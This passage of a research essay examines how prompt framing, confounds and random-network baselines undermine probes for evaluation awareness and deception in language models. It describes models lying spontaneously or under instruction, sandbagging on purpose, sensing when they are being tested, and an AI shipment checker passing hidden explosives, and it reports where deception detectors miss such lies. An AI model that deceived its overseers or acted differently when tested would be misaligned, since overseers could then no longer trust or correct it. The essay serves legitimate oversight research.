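Min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂. With F₁ = 25 and F₂ = 4, it is about 3.4. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that using F₁ or F₂ alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also found that min F′ is too cautious when the words differ little from one another.

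Raaijmakers and colleagues, in a reply to Clark summarised by Schuurman (2011), argue that researchers seldom pick their words at random, and that careful matching makes the two lists more alike than random lists would be. Using the same words in both conditions has a similar effect. Either method greatly reduces the bias in F₁, so they consider F₁ sufficient when either is done well.

### Twenty faces and three shapes

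Westfall and colleagues showed how much the fallacy matters in brain imaging. They reviewed 100 randomly chosen fMRI experiments and judged that 63 used several stimuli to draw a conclusion about a wider category. They knew of no such experiment that treated both participants and stimuli as samples.

Their alternative, the random stimulus model, gives each stimulus its own response strength, shared by all participants, and estimates how much these strengths vary. The more the strengths vary, the less certain the difference between categories is. They applied the model to recordings of 111 people who viewed ten angry faces, ten fearful faces and three geometric shapes. The z values in the table are the estimated difference divided by its uncertainty, and a region counts as significant if z exceeds 3.

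| | Standard analysis | Random stimulus model |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala, faces against shapes | z = 26 | z = 2.8 |
| Amygdala, angry against fearful faces | z = 3.3 | z = 0.7 |
| Regions that distinguish faces from shapes | 59 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Regions that distinguish angry from fearful faces | 27 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

These drops show that 23 stimuli are weak evidence about faces in general, not that the regions don't respond to faces. The result for the fusiform face area, the region best known for preferring faces, fell from z = 31 to non-significant because the region's response varied so much from one face to another. In many of the recordings that Westfall and colleagues analysed, all participants saw the stimuli in the same order, so the model may have treated some order effects as differences between stimuli.

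Using more stimuli largely solves the problem. In another task, the experimenters drew arithmetic problems from a pool of over 7,000, and the average z fell only from 8.5 to 8.1 under the new model. When nearly everyone heard the same six stories, the average z fell from 4.8 to 2.7. In simulations with few stimuli and many participants, the standard analysis had a false positive rate of up to 65% at the 5% significance level.

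Probe studies often use hundreds or thousands of texts, but many still have this problem because they wrap every text in the same instruction, which gives them a sample of only one instruction.

### Thirty-six framings of a test

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how changing the instruction affects probes for evaluation awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had found that evaluation awareness increases with model size across 15 models, while Manek (2026) had found that it decreases with size across 11. Each study had used one framing, the wording placed around a task to suggest a test or real use.

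Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe real use, and put the same task texts inside all of them. Each of the 36 pairings of a test framing with a real-use framing gives a direction. This design meets the condition in the reply to Clark, since both kinds of framing contain the same texts and their content largely cancels out.

Noël then used each direction to separate 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or deployment, in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect separation. The table shows three of the 36 pairs, all with the same test framing, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. The right-hand column shows the correlation between the score and log model size.

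| Real-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between evaluation awareness and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. A researcher could therefore report that evaluation awareness rises with size, falls with size or has no relation to it, depending on how she describes ordinary use.

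Correlations across four models are easy to overinterpret. The correlation of −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. Even +0.94 falls just short of conventional significance with four points. But the trends are not just noise from the choice of scoring prompts. When Noël split these prompts into halves, the 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other. Each pair of framings reliably produces its own trend in these four models, but the trend may not be related to size, because the models also differ in other ways.

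The sign also varied in two other model families. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to almost +1 across six Qwen3 models, and from −0.84 to almost +1 across four OLMo-2 models. Two thirds of the Qwen3 correlations and 83% of the OLMo-2 correlations were positive, so larger models may tend to score higher. But a researcher who used only one pair of framings would still have had a fair chance of finding a negative correlation.

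One might object that Noël chose unusually varied framings. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within the range that the 36 pairs produced, but this is a weak defence because that range covers nearly every possible correlation. A better defence is that the framings read like instructions a researcher might write.

The directions differ as well as the scores. Two directions from the same pair of framings, built from separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means that they are identical. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. In a space with so many dimensions, unrelated directions would have a cosine near 0, so the framings do share something. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all of them. Averaging is one way to get closer to that common part. If the framings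 were independent draws, the average of six directions would have an expected cosine of about 0.78 with the average of six others:

6 × 0.37 / (1 + 5 × 0.37) ≈ 0.78

### Why more framings help

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972 for measurements that depend on choices such as which examiner marks a test. The theory divides the variance in the scores among its sources, here the models, framings and scoring prompts (the items). Differences between the models' average scores accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

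For a comparison of models, it does no harm if one framing raises every model's score by the same amount. The damage comes from interactions, where one framing favours one model and another framing favours a different one. The generalizability coefficient takes this into account. It runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well the observed differences between models reflect those that endless framings and items would give. With k framings and n blocks of items, it is:

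M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the interaction of model and framing, I is the variance from the interaction of model and items, and R is the remainder. More items reduce only the terms divided by n. With one framing, F stays at full size no matter how many items the researcher collects. Noël estimates that F is 13.4 times as large as I.

If M is 1, values of about 46 for F, 3.4 for I and 5 for R fit Noël's published coefficients, shown in the top three rows below. The other two rows follow from the same values.

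| Framings | Blocks of items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.021 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.67 |

So adding items barely reduces the error with a single framing, but it helps once there are many, because I/n is then the largest source of error. Noël recommends about nine framings for a coefficient of 0.80, the conventional standard. That figure assumes that the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the differences Noël measured, no number of framings would reach 0.80 without more items.

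A small share for the model does not by itself prove that the measurement is bad, because four models from one family may be about equally aware of being tested, and even a perfect measurement would then find little variance between them. The other families illustrate this, with model shares of 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. The large interaction, which appeared in all three families, is stronger evidence against single-framing comparisons. Agreement among the 36 rankings of the Qwen2.5 models was only 0.066 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

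Details of the analysis can matter more than the framing. Noël compared 12 implementations of the published method that differed in choices such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a probe built from 16 matched pairs that all use the same wording. One prompt in each pair says "You are talking to a real user" and the other says "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best layer, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models. Noël's results suggest that adding pairs with the same wording would hardly change the probe's direction, while a new wording might change it a lot. This possible dependence on wording is a bigger problem for comparing the six models than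 for the claim that each one carries some relevant information.

### Word choice in the scoring set

Noël's 400 scoring prompts confound format with purpose, as do the benchmarks that Devbunova crossed with format. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real users' requests. A bag-of-words classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 after Noël shuffled the labels. It relied on words such as "choice" and "would" for testing, and "write" and "message" for deployment.

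Unlike the directions, the classifier was trained on labelled prompts from this set, so its higher score doesn't show that the directions rely on wording. But results on this set can't distinguish a direction for testing from one for multiple choice. Nguyen and colleagues validated their yes-or-no probe on the same set. Prompt length and special characters predicted the labels poorly there, which made the probe look more specific than these results can show.

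To find out how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël took Manek's 204 pairs of prompts and randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, this keeps the texts and removes the meaning of the labels. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They scored this high partly because the score takes the best of all the layers and counts an AUROC of 0.3 as highly as one of 0.7. Multiple-choice questions and users' requests also lie far apart in activation space, so many directions partly separate them.

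Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better. Noël estimated how much of each score came from picking the best layer and subtracted it, but this lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël could not run the meaningless-direction test on their models or check whether the trend would hold under other framings.

### Deception probes and their instructions

To detect deception from a model's activations, developers often train probes using instructions to lie. In Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the model receives the same beginning of a factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. Because the statement is the same, whatever the probe uses must come from the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the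 same is true of several earlier training sets for lie detectors.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, statements, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception on other datasets, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on which options the researchers included, and they tried only three layers in Gemma and only short factual statements. Still, the result resembles Noël's in that changing the texts had much less effect than changing the words around them.

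They interpret it differently, however, arguing that deception comes in many kinds and that each pair of instructions yields a probe suited to some of them. The default probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Picking the best of their specialised probes for each dataset raised this to 0.797. Some of that gain would appear even if all the probes were equally good, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually above average. They acknowledge that 0.797 is an upper limit, and report that matching probes to known kinds of deception also tended to help on synthetic data.

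They wrote one pair of instructions for each kind of deception, so their design cannot fully separate the effect of the kind from the effect of the wording. With ten pairs for "concealment" and ten for "exaggeration", they could have checked whether probes for the same kind resemble each other more than probes for different kinds.

### Lies without an instruction

A deployed model that deceives its users will usually do so without being instructed to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) separated instructed from uninstructed deception for detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The AUROC on all deceptive responses together was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model, but over 90% of these responses followed an instruction to deceive.

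The researchers then calculated how often a deceptive response scored higher than the truthful response to the same prompt, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 90% to 100% of the time for instructed deception and 53% to 72% of the time for spontaneous deception. At the normal threshold, the detectors flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one.

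Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the missed lies were subtle. In one example, an AI system that checks shipments has let through explosives disguised as religious artefacts. The "deceptive" response discloses this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector's scores for the two are within 0.01 of each other. A detector can hardly separate responses that differ so little, and some responses labelled deceptive may not be deceptive. Researchers would need spontaneous lies as blatant as the instructed ones to settle the question.

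Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B, using spontaneous lies from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive. The best probe trained on instructed deception detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.918, and a probe trained on the spontaneous lies detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, far above chance. Probes that classified the kind of deception did worse. After training on instructed examples, they correctly identified nearly all the honest responses but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

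The two studies may disagree because Luikham's lies were more obvious. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared responses to the same prompt, which removes differences between scenarios. If some of Luikham's scenarios led to more lies than others, the probes could have scored well partly by recognising the scenario.

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then reduced the training activations to 100 directions (principal components) and asked a language model which ones seemed to capture deception rather than features of the role-play. Training only on the 19 directions it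 chose raised the two lower scores to 0.881 and 0.662. Choosing the directions with labelled examples from the new datasets instead raised them to 0.929 and 0.832. The original probe had therefore learned the wrong mixture of directions, and more role-play of the same kind would probably not have corrected it.

### The dead salmon

One test of a result is whether it generalises to new stimuli, and another is whether the same method also finds it where it should not exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment by Bennett and colleagues, who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found points in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

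The analysis ran a test at every point without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan has 50,000 points and the threshold is p < 0.001, noise alone will produce about 50 false positives. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, whose activations seemed to encode the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove many of the individual correlations, but a probe on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing. The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many random networks. If B random networks are tested, the p-value is:

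p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The study applied this test to three kinds of probe:

- Sentiment: every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks.
- Parts of speech: only the middle layers did significantly better.
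- Locations of places: in the small language model Pythia 160M, the word vectors that enter the network already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network.

The third result suggests that much of the world map Wu and colleagues found in language models may already be present in the vectors for the place names, before the model processes them further. Those vectors are also learned in training, so the model has learned something about geography either way.

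### What a random network still contains

A random network is a stricter comparison than a dead salmon. The salmon's brain contains no information about the photographs, so any effect is a false positive. A random network receives the actual text and gives each word its own vector, so its activations still contain information about which words are present. A sentiment probe trained on those activations can use words like "wonderful" and "boring", much as a bag-of-words classifier would. The probe's accuracy is then real but doesn't depend on anything the network learned. The same distinction matters for untrained image networks, some of which contain units that seem to respond to the number of objects in an image.

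A trained network that doesn't beat random ones may still represent the concept. The sentiment probes averaged activations over every word in a text, which favours word counts. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two networks are equal. A trained network can also beat random ones because it has learned to recognise a confound. A model trained on many exams will represent the layout of an exam question better than a random network, so a probe for evaluation awareness could pass this test by detecting layout.

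In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model explain each sampled feature, then tested how well the explanation identified the words that activate the feature. Researchers often treat a high score on such a test as evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

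The trained and random models often had similar scores. Both scored far above a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed even the word's identity. In random models, a feature tended to respond to one word or a few, but in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A feature that detects only one word can still get an excellent score, because an explanation such as "responds to the word 'bank'" is easy to write and verify.

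Bricken and colleagues (2023) had reported that such scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer models. Heap and colleagues also found that small random models scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered considerably more structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that in language, unlike chess, a single rare word often corresponds to a useful concept, so a random network can preserve many concepts just by keeping words distinct.

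They do not conclude that SAEs fail to find anything learned in training. An SAE may describe a random network quite accurately, since such a network mostly preserves the words of its input. Their evidence is about the score, which does not distinguish features tied to particular words from more abstract ones. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and directly measuring how abstract the features are. Their own measure, the spread of a feature's activity over different words, is rough because a feature that responds to many unrelated words would also score highly.
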